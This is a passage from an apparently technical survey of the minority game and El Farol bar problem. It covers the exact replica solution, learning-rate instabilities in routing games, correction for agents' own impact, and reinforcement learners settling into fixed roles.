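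The payoff does matter when alpha is very small. There the standard game has lower volatility than the others, again because of ties. When every correct prediction earns exactly one point, the strategies' scores are tied after every second appearance of a history, and the agents split evenly the next time it appears. When the prize varies with the size of the minority, two scores are almost never exactly equal, so the agents crowd onto one side at every appearance instead of every second one.

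Volatility on the crowded side of the curve also depends on how the game starts. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* notes that the high volatility at small alpha occurs when all scores begin at zero. In *Effects of payoff functions and preference distributions in an adaptive population*, Yang, Ting and Wong (2007) gave agents different initial preferences among their strategies. The more varied the preferences were, the fewer agents switched at the same time. When the prize was proportional to the imbalance, enough variety made the volatility vanish. When it was proportional to the square of the imbalance, some games settled into small swings and others developed large ones, depending on the initial state.

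## What the exact solution shows: agents remove predictability, not waste

The crowd-anticrowd theory explains the shape of the volatility curve but takes some of its inputs from simulations. In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina derived the long-run behaviour of a very large population from the rules alone. They found that agents who each follow their own scores behave, on average, as if they were jointly making the public record useless for predicting the winner. Their scores do not lead them to split evenly, so a game can be unpredictable in this sense and still have very few winners.

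### Predictability

Take one history, such as LR, and average the imbalance over all the rounds in which it was the current history. If the average is +6, with right counted as +1, the right side tends to be crowded after LR, and anyone who sees LR can profit by going left. If the average is zero, LR gives no help. Predictability, H, combines all the histories:

H = the average over all 2^m histories of (mean imbalance after that history)²

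Squaring stops a positive mean after one history from cancelling a negative mean after another. *Minority Games* reports simulations of 101 agents with two strategies each. With a memory length of m = 5, each side won about half the time after every history, but at m = 6, one side won noticeably more often after many of them.

Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, describe H as the information an outsider could exploit. Suppose the prize is −a·A and a newcomer always picks the side that tends to be emptier after the current history. Its average payoff is the size of the mean imbalance after each history, averaged over histories, minus 1 because its own choice adds to the side it joins.

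H and volatility can differ widely, as three arrangements of 101 agents show. H is divided by N here to put it on the same scale as volatility.

| Arrangement | H/N | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| After half the histories, the same 51 agents go right and the rest go left; after the other half, they swap sides | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Everyone flips a fair coin | 0 | 1 |
| All 101 go right the first time a history comes up, left the second time, and so on | 0 | 101 |

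In the top row, anyone who knows the pattern can predict every round, but almost nothing is wasted. In the bottom row, each side wins half the time after every history, so the history doesn't help predict the winning side, yet no agent ever wins. An observer who remembered which side won the last time the same history came up could still predict every round, so H = 0 only rules out prediction from the last m winning sides alone.

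### Fixed and variable choices

With two strategies per agent, the argument starts by separating the choices an agent can change from those it cannot. If both of an agent's strategies list the same side for a history, the agent's choice there is fixed, whatever the scores are. If they list different sides, the choice is variable. For the agents X, Y and Z in the earlier example, with right as +1 and left as −1, the tables become:

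| History | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | variable, +1 | fixed, −1 | fixed, −1 |
| LR | variable, −1 | fixed, +1 | variable, +1 |
| RL | fixed, +1 | variable, −1 | fixed, +1 |
| RR | fixed, −1 | fixed, +1 | variable, −1 |

A variable cell shows the choice in the agent's first strategy, and the second strategy has the opposite choice. In randomly drawn tables, about half the cells are variable.

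An agent's lean, q, is the share of rounds in which it uses its first strategy minus the share in which it uses its second. It runs from +1 (always the first) to −1 (always the second). If histories come up at random, the mean imbalance after a history is the sum of the fixed choices plus each variable number times that agent's lean:

- after LL: −2 + q(X)
- after LR: 1 − q(X) + q(Z)
- after RL: 2 − q(Y)
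- after RR: −q(Z)

### Why the scores push H down

Suppose strategies score in proportion to the imbalance, so that a strategy listing the choice a gains −a·A. If an agent's variable number for the current history is v, its first strategy's lead over its second changes by −2vA. Over many rounds, the lead therefore drifts at an average rate of

−2 × the average over histories of (v × mean imbalance)

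where v is zero for histories with a fixed choice. Now suppose that the agent's lean rises slightly. The mean imbalance after each history rises by v times as much, so H changes at a rate of

+2 × the average over histories of (v × mean imbalance)

The two expressions differ only in sign, so each agent's lead drifts in the direction that lowers H, and it drifts faster where H is steeper. This is gradient descent on the surface that H forms over all possible leans.

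Agents reduce H without needing to know what it is. If too many agents go right after LR, strategies that list left for LR gain points. Agents who hold such a strategy use it more often, and the right side becomes less crowded after LR. This continues until the mean imbalance after LR is zero or no agent can adjust its choices any further.

Agents don't learn to reduce volatility because their scores add up signed imbalances. If the imbalance after LR is +20 once and −20 the next time, the changes to the scores cancel and the agents have no reason to behave differently, even though both rounds add to volatility.

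### Frozen and fickle agents

If X, Y and Z each use their two strategies equally often, H is 2.25. Its lowest possible value is 0.5, which it reaches when X and Y each settle on their first strategy (q(X) = q(Y) = 1) and Z keeps switching (q(Z) = 0).

Agents like X and Y are frozen, meaning that one of their strategies keeps gaining points on the other and its lead grows without limit. Agents like Z are fickle, because neither strategy gains on the other in the long run, so the lead stays small and keeps switching between them. Z cannot settle on one strategy because, whenever its strategies disagree, X and Y are on opposite sides. Z's own choice then creates the majority, so the strategy it has just used loses ground.

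X and Y each win half their rounds in this state, and Z never wins. Frozen agents also earn more on average than the others in larger populations, according to *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*.

### What the replica method computes

With thousands of agents, the minimum of H depends on thousands of leans and on every entry in every strategy table. Physicists had already met this kind of problem in spin glasses, magnetic alloys with irregular forces between their atoms. Each atom's magnetism can flip up or down, but the forces never change. This fixed randomness is called quenched disorder. The minority game has the same structure because the strategies are random but fixed, while agents keep switching between them. An agent's current strategy corresponds to the direction of an atom's magnetism, and the overlap between two agents' variable choices corresponds to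 the force between two atoms.

The replica method finds the lowest H for a typical draw of strategies, in four steps:

1. Give every possible combination of leans the weight e^(−βH), and call the sum of the weights Z. As β grows, the combinations with the lowest H dominate the sum, and −(ln Z)/β approaches the minimum of H.
2. In a very large population, almost every draw of strategies has the same minimum per agent. Averaging ln Z over all draws therefore gives the right answer for a typical one.
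3. The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, but the average of Z^n is manageable when n is a whole number, because Z^n describes n copies, or replicas, of a population with the same strategies.
4. As n approaches zero, (Z^n − 1)/n approaches ln Z. Extend the formula for whole numbers to fractions, and let n shrink to zero.

The last step is a shortcut physicists use that has not been rigorously proved. The calculation also assumes that all the replicas behave alike, which is justified here because H has only one valley.

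The method reduces the whole population to one typical agent, who feels a random push z from everybody else. The push follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the agent's lean is

q = z × √((1 + Q)/alpha), cut off at −1 and +1

Here Q is the average of q² over all agents, so it has to match the leans that the formula produces. Agents whose push takes them past the cut-off are frozen. The other results follow from Q and the share of fickle agents:

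- H/N = ½(1 + Q)(1 − fickle share/alpha)²
- volatility = H/N + ½(1 − Q)

These formulas hold for very large populations with random histories, when alpha is at or above the critical value. The table applies them to the values of alpha that 101 agents would have.

| Memory m | Alpha | Frozen agents | H/N | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.3% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1.27 | 37% | 0.19 | 0.42 |
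| 6 | 0.63 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| (critical value) | 0.3374 | 66% | 0 | 0.11 |

### The critical value

H reaches zero when the share of fickle agents equals alpha, which happens at an alpha of 0.3374. About two thirds of the agents are then frozen, or 67 in a population of 101.

Marsili and colleagues explain the condition by counting equations and unknowns. Removing all predictability means bringing the mean imbalance to zero after each of the 2^m histories, which gives 2^m equations. Frozen agents cannot adjust, so the only unknowns are the leans of the fickle agents. If there are fewer fickle agents than histories, their leans cannot satisfy all the equations, and some predictability remains. At the critical value, the number of fickle agents equals the number of histories.

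*Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, which predates the exact solution, reported that the share of frozen agents falls to zero as alpha decreases to the critical value. In the exact solution, this share instead rises to two thirds and then drops abruptly to zero, if all scores start equal.

Above the critical value, H has a single minimum. The agents end up there whatever their starting scores, so an initial preference for one strategy makes no difference in the long run. Below the critical value, H is zero across a whole region, and the agents can settle at many different points in it.

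The starting scores decide which point the agents reach. If two agents hold the same pair of strategies but one starts with a preference for the first, every round changes both agents' scores by the same amounts, so the difference between them never goes away. *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* shows that starting differences also persist in the population as a whole. Each history can shift the agents' leads, the gaps between their two strategies' scores, in only one pattern, which depends on their strategy tables. When there are more fickle agents than histories, these patterns cannot change some differences between the leads, however many rounds are played.

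These lasting differences reduce waste. In Marsili and Challet's calculations for agents who react weakly to score differences, volatility is lowest when initial preferences are very strong. With such preferences, volatility falls in proportion to alpha, so adding agents with the same memory does not increase the variance of the imbalance.

### More strategies

The critical value rises with S, the number of strategies per agent. Marsili and colleagues found that it is very close to S/2 − 0.66, although they could not prove that this formula is exact. It gives 0.34 for two strategies, 0.84 for three and 1.34 for four.

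As long as H is positive, each agent has a reason to want more strategies, because a larger set makes it easier to exploit the remaining pattern. If every agent gets more, however, the critical value can rise above alpha. With 101 agents and a memory of 6, alpha is 0.63, which is above the critical value for two strategies per agent but below it for three. Below the critical value, further strategies raise volatility. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each pursue their own advantage overuse a shared resource.

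### Unpredictable but wasteful

The formula volatility = H/N + ½(1 − Q) assumes that the agents switch independently of one another. In general there is a third term:

volatility = H/N + ½(1 − Q) + the effect of agents switching together

Above the critical value, the third term is zero. Agents who adapt to remove predictability then also reduce waste, because H is part of volatility and frozen agents do not switch.

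Below the critical value, H is zero and the second term is at most one half. The agents would therefore always beat coin-flippers if they switched independently. Any volatility above one half comes from agents switching together, in the crowds described earlier. These crowds can be very large without creating any predictability because they alternate between the two sides. The size of the swings around the averages that determine H depends not only on those averages but also on how strongly the agents react to differences in score.

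### Assumptions and later solutions

The exact solution assumes a very large population, with alpha held constant as the population grows. Every strategy entry is an independent coin toss, and all agents see the same history, drawn at random with equal probabilities. Scores change in proportion to the imbalance, although Challet and colleagues report similar conclusions for the original one-point rule. Challet and Marsili found that with real histories, the critical value is the same but the share of frozen agents above it is different.

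The first derivation also replaced the noisy changes in scores with their averages. Other physicists objected that the noise does not disappear, even in a very large population. Marsili and Challet put the noise back into the equations and confirmed that the agents' long-run leans still minimise H. In a steady state, all the strategies an agent uses must gain points at the same rate, and those it has abandoned cannot gain any faster. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of H. But H falls steadily towards this minimum only if the agents learn very slowly. Otherwise the leans fluctuate around the values that minimise it.

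In *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, Heimel and Coolen solved the game by following the scores through time, without using H or replicas. They studied a version in which agents update their scores only after many rounds, and reduced the population to one representative agent whose past choices affect its later ones. They found the same critical value, 0.33740, and the same condition, that the fickle share equals alpha. Above that value, their predicted share of frozen agents closely matched simulations of 4,000 agents.

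Their method also covers part of the region below the critical value of alpha, where minimising H does not determine the outcome. They found two kinds of solution in the limit as alpha approaches zero. If the agents start with weak preferences between their strategies, volatility grows without limit, in proportion to 1/alpha. If every agent's initial preference exceeds about 0.242 in the units of their equations, volatility can shrink towards zero. Above the critical value, their formula for volatility is only approximate, because volatility depends on short-term fluctuations as well as long-run averages.

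The transition also needs some overlap between the histories that different agents see, but the histories need not be identical. *Structure-preserving desynchronization of minority games* (2009) simulates agents that each play only in some rounds, chosen at random, and have their own histories. When only one agent played per round on average, the transition disappeared over the whole range of alpha tested. In populations that started below the critical value, the swings dropped abruptly as soon as agents played in fewer than all the rounds, but the populations stayed on the unpredictable side of the transition as long as each agent played in at least about half the rounds. Below that level, the share of frozen agents rose quickly.

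## Reacting too strongly and ignoring one's own effect

To isolate the effect of how strongly agents react to their scores, De Martino and Marsili use a version of the game without history or strategy tables.

### A game with no history

Each agent has a leaning, y, which is positive if it favours the right and negative if it favours the left. The agent goes right with probability e^y/(e^y + e^−y), which is 50 per cent at y = 0 and 88 per cent at y = 1. If right counts as +1 and left as −1, its average choice is tanh y, which is close to y for small leanings and levels off at +1 and −1 for large ones.

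After each round, every agent moves its leaning against the imbalance:

new leaning = old leaning − Γ × A/N

Γ (gamma) is the learning rate. If Γ is 1 and everyone went right, each leaning falls by 1.

Suppose that all agents start with the same leaning. They then always share one, because each round moves all of them by the same amount. In a large population, A/N is close to the average choice, so

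y(t+1) = y(t) − Γ tanh y(t)

The leaning y stays constant only at y = 0, where everyone flips a fair coin. Near that point tanh y is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies the leaning by about 1 − Γ. If Γ is 0.5, about half of a small leaning remains after a round, and if Γ is 1, almost none does. If Γ is between 1 and 2, the agents overshoot to the other side, but by less each time. Balance is stable only when Γ is below 2, because above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last.

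The table shows the share of agents on the right over time, starting from 55 per cent, for two learning rates that De Martino and Marsili also use.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1.8 | 55% | 46% | 53% | 47% | 52% | 48% | 51% | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| Γ = 2.5 | 55% | 43% | 61% | 34% | 71% | 23% | 82% | 16% | 85% | 15% |

At Γ = 2.5 the swings stop growing because tanh levels off. They settle where each round reverses the leaning y, which requires 2y = 2.5 tanh y. This gives a y of about 0.89 and an average choice of 0.71. About 86 per cent of the agents then choose the same side in each round, and that side alternates from one round to the next. For 101 agents the volatility is about 51, compared with 1 for coin-flippers, even though the imbalance averages zero over time.

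Fast learning raises volatility even below the limit. In a finite population, random choices produce small imbalances, and agents who react to them carry them into the next round. For identical agents, volatility is about 2/(2 − Γ), which is 2 at Γ = 1 and 10 at Γ = 1.8. So identical agents who learn by this rule never beat the random-choice benchmark, and they approach it only by learning very slowly.

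### Different starting leanings raise the limit

If agents start with different leanings, the differences last, again because every leaning moves by the same amount. Balance is then stable for learning rates up to

2 / (1 − the average of tanh² over the agents' leanings)

This value is 2 when everyone is undecided and higher otherwise, because decided agents barely change their behaviour when their leanings shift. If a round lowers every leaning by 0.5, an undecided agent's chance of going right falls from 50 to 27 per cent, but that of an agent with a leaning of 2 falls only from 98 to 95 per cent.

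If half the agents start at +1 and half at −1, the limit is about 4.8. If their initial leanings are normally distributed, it is about 2.4 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 3.3 for a standard deviation of 1. A population that learns at Γ = 2.5 would therefore keep flipping with the narrower distribution and settle down with the wider one.

Variety also reduces waste below the limit. For slow learners, volatility is 1 minus the average of tanh², so the population split between +1 and −1 has a volatility of about 0.42. The variance of the imbalance grows as N² above the limit regardless of variety, as in the crowded regime of the full game.

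### Growing traffic

In this model, the push on each agent depends only on the share of agents on each side, so the number of agents doesn't matter. On a road, a bad choice causes more delay as the number of cars grows. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) showed in *The route to chaos in routing games* that a fixed learning rate becomes too high once there is enough traffic.

They studied drivers who choose between two roads every day. The delay on each road is proportional to the traffic on it, and there are so many drivers that no single one affects the delay. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm in machine learning. Each day, a driver multiplies the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, where ε is a small learning rate, and then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If x is the share of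 traffic on the first road, the next day's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)))

Here b is the first road's share at equilibrium, when both delays are equal. The number a is proportional to total traffic and, for small ε, roughly proportional to ε.

For two identical roads, b is one half, and writing x as (1 + tanh y)/2 turns this rule into y(t+1) = y(t) − (a/4) tanh y(t). This is the map of the no-history game with Γ = a/4, so the limit Γ = 2 corresponds to a = 8. Chotibut and colleagues proved that traffic always converges to an even split if a is at most 8. Above 8, all but an exceptional set of starting points lead to a two-day cycle.

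If the delay on each road equals the number of cars on it and ε is 1 per cent, a reaches 8 at about 398 cars.

| Cars | Share on the busier road | Total delay compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 86% | 1.51 |
| 600 | 93% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.97 |

A smaller ε only changes the number of cars at which the cycle begins, which is about 4,000 when ε is 0.1 per cent. The ratio in the last column approaches 2, the worst possible value, at which everybody is on the same road.

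Analysing the equilibrium alone would not reveal this. Computer scientists measure how much selfish behaviour worsens outcomes by the price of anarchy, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is exactly 1 because the equilibrium is also the best outcome, but the drivers lose time because they never reach it.

### Chaos that averages out to equilibrium

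If the roads differ, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is about 9.5 for a road that should carry 70 per cent of the traffic. Chotibut and colleagues calculated for that case that a two-day cycle appears as traffic grows, then a four-day cycle, and then chaos. They also proved that any unequal pair of roads becomes chaotic with enough traffic, in the sense defined by Li and Yorke. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points, and the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

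Even so, the long-run average share of traffic on each road is exactly its equilibrium share. The log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), change by −a(x − b) each day, so the sum of the daily deviations x − b equals the total change in the log-odds divided by −a. The log-odds stay within fixed bounds because the share on a road never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 100 per cent. The sum of the deviations is therefore also bounded, and their average shrinks to zero as the number of days grows.

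Learners can incur a large loss even when their average behavior looks like equilibrium. With 500 cars on two identical roads, each road carries 250 cars on average, so a driver who took the same road every day would face an average delay of 250. The learners average about 378, because most of them are on whichever road is crowded that day. Chotibut and colleagues prove more generally that the learners' regret, their average loss compared with the better fixed choice, is proportional to the average squared distance from equilibrium.

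Theorems guarantee that learners of this kind do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in the long run if their learning rate shrinks over time. Chotibut and colleagues reply that with many drivers, a long and inefficient stretch of chaos can come before the guarantee takes effect. If traffic also grows slowly, the chaos may never end.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, extend the argument to delays that rise more steeply than traffic. If delay grows as the p-th power of traffic, putting all N agents on one road makes the delay proportional to N^p, which is 2^p times the delay under an even split, (N/2)^p. They prove that under standard learning rules the time-averaged delay reaches 2^p times the even-split delay, or 16 times for p = 4. To guarantee convergence, the agents have to divide their learning rate by the largest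 possible congestion, which grows as N^p, so they hardly respond to the delays they experience.

### Forgetting, variety and adaptive learning rates

Forgetting makes the cycles simpler but brings them on sooner. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) let the drivers' log-odds decay by a fraction σ each day before they react to the latest delays. With two identical roads, the limit on a is 8 − 4σ, so if drivers forget half their past each day, traffic becomes unstable at 6 instead of 8. But when the equilibrium puts 40 per cent of the traffic on one road, forgetting a quarter of the past postpones chaos to a much higher a, and forgetting half rules it out, leaving at most a two-day cycle. The group notes that estimates from experiments with people often imply strong reactions, sometimes with a in double digits, so the instability could occur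 in practice.

Drivers in these models all behave alike. Variety helps in the no-history game, so it might help here too. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, gave a large population different starting beliefs and learning rates. They proved that traffic converges whenever every driver's a is below 8, and that the starting beliefs determine which drivers end up favouring which road. Variety can therefore raise the limit, but with unequal roads, high enough learning rates still lead to chaos.

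Adaptive learning rates do not remove the problem either, according to *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023). In that model, agents learn faster when the two routes look about equally good, to try to find out which is better.

### Why unused strategies look too good

In the minority game, each agent has some effect on the total. The usual way of scoring strategies ignores this effect, treating each agent like a single driver on a crowded road, whose choice is too small to matter.

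Suppose that 51 agents go right and 50 go left, so the imbalance A is +1. Under the graded payoff of −a·A (without the division by N), an agent on the right gets −1. It also scores its other strategy, which listed left, as though using it would have earned +1. But if the agent had gone left, 51 agents would have been on the left and it would still have earned −1, so the standard scoring overrates the unused strategy by 2.

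The same happened with agent Z's unused strategy in the earlier example. An unused strategy gains 2 points too many whenever it lists the side the agent did not take, and the right number when it lists the same side. Two randomly drawn strategies disagree after half the histories, so unused strategies gain about 1 point too many per round on average. When an agent switches to an unused strategy, that strategy performs worse than its record suggested, while the one the agent dropped starts to look better.

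An error of 1 can matter even in a large population, where the imbalance is typically of the order of √N, or about 10 for 101 agents. An agent's effect on its own payoff always has the same sign, whereas the imbalance caused by others changes sign from one history to the next. Averaged over 64 histories, random imbalances of about 10 shrink to about 1.3, which is comparable with the error. De Martino and Marsili, in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, compare accounting for this effect to a correction physicists make for magnetic atoms, each of which would otherwise appear to influence itself.

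### Optimising agents who lose to their own strategies

Satinover and Sornette (2007), in *"Illusion of Control" in Minority and Parrondo Games*, measured how much worse agents do than the strategies they hold, using a version of the game in which scores cover only the last few rounds. With 31 agents, a memory of 2, two strategies each and scores based on the last round alone, agents who always used their better-scoring strategy averaged −0.22 a round, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. This corresponds to winning 39 per cent of rounds. The strategies they held averaged −0.06, or 47 per cent. Calculation and simulation gave the same figures.

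Each agent uses one of its two strategies in a round and leaves the other idle. The strategies in use averaged −0.22, so the idle ones must have averaged about +0.10 for the overall average to be −0.06. Part of this apparent profit is the scoring error, since the idle strategies' scores leave out the effect they would have had on the total.

Satinover and Sornette argue that the error explains only part of the loss. They added agents with only one strategy, who always had to play it and so bore its full effect, and these agents also did better than the optimisers. The rest of the loss comes from crowding, which is enough by itself to make agents do worse. In the example of drivers choosing between two roads, each driver's own effect on the delays is zero, but the drivers still do worse than they would by sticking to either road.

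Two further results fit the crowding explanation. Agents did better the more similar their own strategies were to each other, because choosing between near-identical strategies hardly changes what they do. When a few agents used their worst-scoring strategy, they beat everyone else and made a profit on average, because few others were using strategies like theirs. This works only for a small minority, such as 3 agents out of 31.

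The first paper reported that the effect holds for all settings. A follow-up, *Illusory versus Genuine Control in Agent-Based Games* (Satinover and Sornette, 2008), narrows the claim. If scores cover the whole game and the agents play until the game reaches a steady state, the agents do slightly better than their strategies near the critical value of alpha. Agents who have frozen on one strategy do exactly as well as that strategy, which is their best. Near the critical value, reaching a steady state takes far more than 3,200 rounds even with 31 agents, and Satinover and Sornette doubt that any real market stays the same for long enough.

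Agents do benefit from choosing the best-scoring strategy in games that reward being in the majority, and in a game that rewards them for predicting the next round's total. The loss therefore comes from combining this learning rule with a reward for acting differently from the others.

### Correcting for one's own effect

An agent can correct the error by leaving its own choice out of the imbalance it reacts to. In the no-history game, the rule for updating leanings becomes

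new leaning = old leaning − Γ × (A − η × own choice)/N

The number η (eta) sets the size of the correction. At η = 0 the agent reacts to the whole imbalance, and at η = 1 it reacts only to the choices of the other agents.

With the correction, a balanced population no longer stays undecided. If A averages zero and an agent leans slightly to the right, the correction pushes its leaning further right by about Γη tanh y/N a round. Agents who start identical also drift apart, because their coin tosses differ and each one's leaning moves a little towards the side it has just chosen. Each agent eventually settles on a side. With full correction, the two sides are then as even as possible, so A is 0 for an even number of agents and ±1 for an odd number.

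For 101 agents, this is the Nash equilibrium in which the same 50 win every round. The original leanings decide who ends up where.

De Martino and Marsili explain why full correction produces definite choices. In the long run, the agents minimise the sum, over all pairs, of the product of the two agents' average choices. A pair on opposite sides contributes −1 to this sum, and a pair on the same side contributes +1. If the others' average choices stay fixed, the sum changes linearly with one agent's average choice, so it is lowest when that average is either −1 or +1. Each agent must therefore end up always choosing one side.

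The full minority game works in the same way. When an agent has used a strategy that listed a(used), the corrected score for a strategy listing a changes by

−a × (A − η × (a(used) − a))

At η = 1 this is exactly the payoff that the strategy would have earned if the agent had used it. Without the correction, the agents minimise predictability, as the exact solution shows. With it, they minimise

H/N + η × ½(1 − Q)

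where Q is the average of the squared leans, as before. The second term measures how much the agents switch between strategies. At η = 1, the expression is the volatility itself, apart from the effect of agents switching together. The agents then settle on one strategy each, so that Q is 1 and all switching stops. They reach a Nash equilibrium by minimising the waste that standard agents ignore.

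Marsili and colleagues derived a lower bound on volatility at these equilibria, and simulations with two strategies per agent came close to it. With two strategies, the bound is (1 − 0.564/√alpha)² when alpha is above about 0.32, and zero below that. The table compares the bound with the exact solution for standard scoring, at the values of alpha that 101 agents would have.

| Memory m | Alpha | Volatility, standard scoring | Lower bound on volatility at equilibrium |
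|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 1.27 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

More strategies now help the group instead of harming it. At a memory of 6, giving each agent a third strategy lowers the bound to zero.

The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents. De Martino and Marsili checked their formula for this number by counting every equilibrium in games of up to 20 agents. The agents' starting preferences determine which equilibrium they reach, and it is not necessarily the one with the least waste.

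### A small bonus is enough

Agents can get nearly the same result without calculating what would have happened if they had played differently. Marsili and colleagues let them score strategies in the standard way and add a bonus of η to the one they have just used. The standard scoring overrates unused strategies by about 1 a round, so setting η = 1 corrects the average error and brings the long-run outcome close to a Nash equilibrium.

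They then varied η between 0 and 1. With alpha at 0.63, above the critical value, volatility fell smoothly as the bonus increased. With alpha at 0.079 (101 agents with a memory of 3), volatility dropped abruptly as soon as the bonus was above zero. In the crowded regime, where the swings are very large without the bonus, the drop can be several orders of magnitude.

The jump follows from the expression that the agents minimise. Below the critical alpha, H is zero over a region, so any positive bonus, however small, breaks the tie in favour of the points where agents switch least. Above the critical alpha, H has a single lowest point, and a small bonus moves the agents only slightly away from it.

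These results apply to the long run, however, and a smaller bonus takes longer to work. In the no-history game, an agent's leaning takes about N/(Γη) rounds to grow noticeably. For 101 agents with Γ = 1, that is about 100 rounds at full correction (η = 1) and about 10,000 rounds at η = 0.01.

The bonus also benefits each agent that uses it. Marsili and colleagues calculated one agent's average payoff when the others' behaviour stays fixed, and found that this payoff rises as η goes from 0 to 1. At 1, the agent always uses its best strategy. Above 1, it can get stuck with a strategy that happened to do well early on, even if another is better.

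### What the correction requires agents to know

To correct each score exactly, an agent needs to know the size of the imbalance as well as its own choice. It can then subtract its choice from the imbalance and work out what any other choice would have earned.

The public record in the original minority game shows only which side won, not the size of the majority. A losing player would not have gained by switching if the majority was 51, but would have if it was larger.

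The bonus requires much less, because the agent only has to remember which strategy it used. A bonus of 1 corrects the average error when scores change by −a·A, but the size of the bonus has to be rescaled for other scoring rules.

Agents who learn only from the payoffs they receive, as in Q-learning, never make the mistake of ignoring their own effect, since those payoffs already include it. But they find out the other choice's payoff only by trying it.

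## Reinforcement learners and the emergence of lasting roles

Unlike the agents in the original minority game, reinforcement learners have no fixed strategies to rank. They begin without a preference, try their options, and repeat more often the ones that have brought good rewards. When such agents play an anti-coordination game for long enough, they often sort themselves into lasting roles, even if they start out identical.

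### Simple reinforcement at El Farol

Whitehead analysed El Farol customers who learn by a rule that the economists Erev and Roth proposed in 1998 to predict how people play games in experiments. The rule works as if each person kept an urn of green balls for going and red balls for staying home. Each week the person draws a ball at random, acts on its colour, puts it back and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff. Someone who starts with ten balls of each colour has a 50 per cent chance of going. If a good evening at the bar is worth 3, an evening at home 2 and a crowded bar 1, that chance rises to 57 per cent after a good evening at the bar or 52 per cent after a crowded one, and falls to 45 per cent after an evening at home.

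Agents don't need to know how an evening would have gone if they had chosen differently. Balls accumulate in each agent's urn, so each payoff changes the agent's choice probabilities less than the one before. Once the urn holds 2,000 balls, a good evening changes them by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Whitehead proved that, with probability one, the population converges to one of the equilibria in which the same people fill the bar to capacity every week and the rest stay at home. The proof requires all payoffs to be positive and the bar to be too small for everyone. Weekly attendance in Arthur's simulation also averaged the bar's capacity of 60, but the people who attended kept changing.

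### Why randomising does not last

The proof uses the fact that every congestion game is a potential game, which Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996. In a potential game, a single number, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. With the payoffs above and a capacity of 60, the potential rises by 1 with each customer up to the 60th and falls by 1 with each customer after that.

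| Attendance | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 58 | 59 | 60 | 59 | 58 |

The 60th customer earns 3 instead of the 2 available at home, which raises the potential by 1. The 61st earns 1 instead of 2, which lowers the potential by 1.

If people choose at random, the potential becomes an average over the possible attendances, and it forms a surface over everybody's probabilities of going. The slope of the surface in one person's direction is what that person gains on average by going instead of staying home. Under the urn rule, a person's probability y of going changes each week by an average of

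y × (1 − y) × (average gain from going) / (balls in the urn)

Each person therefore tends to move uphill on the same surface, even though they respond only to their own payoffs. Chance pushes people off course less and less as the urns fill, so the population settles where the surface is level.

One of the level places is the equilibrium in which everybody goes with probability of about 0.6. If they all start going slightly more often, the bar is crowded more often and the payoffs push them back. But if only Ann goes slightly more often while Bob goes slightly less often, his absences make going a little better for her and her visits make it a little worse for him, so the payoffs push the two further apart. The equilibrium is like a mountain pass, a low point in one direction and a high point in another. The surface cannot have a peak where several people are randomising, because the average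 potential changes linearly with any one person's probability. Its peaks are the sixty-forty splits, and Whitehead shows that the learners have no chance of settling anywhere else.

The argument extends to customers who learn the attendance even in weeks when they stay home, and Whitehead expects sorting even when customers' tastes differ. It builds on Duffy and Hopkins, who proved a similar result for markets in which profits fall smoothly with each new entrant and also looked for sorting in experiments with people. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, which is a serious gap for a learning rule whose steps keep shrinking.

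### Following the last pattern or going against it

Much cruder learning can also divide a population. *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) introduced what became known as the evolutionary minority game. All agents share a record of which side won the last time each history occurred. Each agent has its own probability p of choosing that side again, and otherwise takes the opposite side. It gains a point for each win and loses one for each loss. When its score falls below a limit d, such as −4, the agent draws a new p from a range around the old one and resets its score to zero.

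In simulations of 101 agents with a memory of 3, the values of p piled up near 0 and 1 whatever values the agents started with, rather than spreading out evenly or gathering around one half. Agents kept the same p for about 80 rounds, compared with the average of 40 expected from coin-flippers, and the split between the sides was more even than with coin flips. Changing the memory length or replacing the record with a random one made little difference. The result depends only on all the agents responding to the same prediction.

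The reason is easiest to see with three agents whose values of p are 0, ½ and 1. The first and last are always on opposite sides, so the middle agent loses every round, like agent Z in the earlier example, and the other two each win half the time. The effect is weaker in larger populations. *Theory of Phase Transition in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, by Chen, Wang and Yuan, gives a formula for it. According to the formula, if 35 of 101 agents have p = ½ and 33 are at each extreme, the extreme agents break even and the middle agents lose about 0.13 points a round.

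These roles last for a while but are not permanent. Agents at the extremes still occasionally run out of points and change p, so each group's membership changes while the groups remain.

### When losing costs more than winning pays

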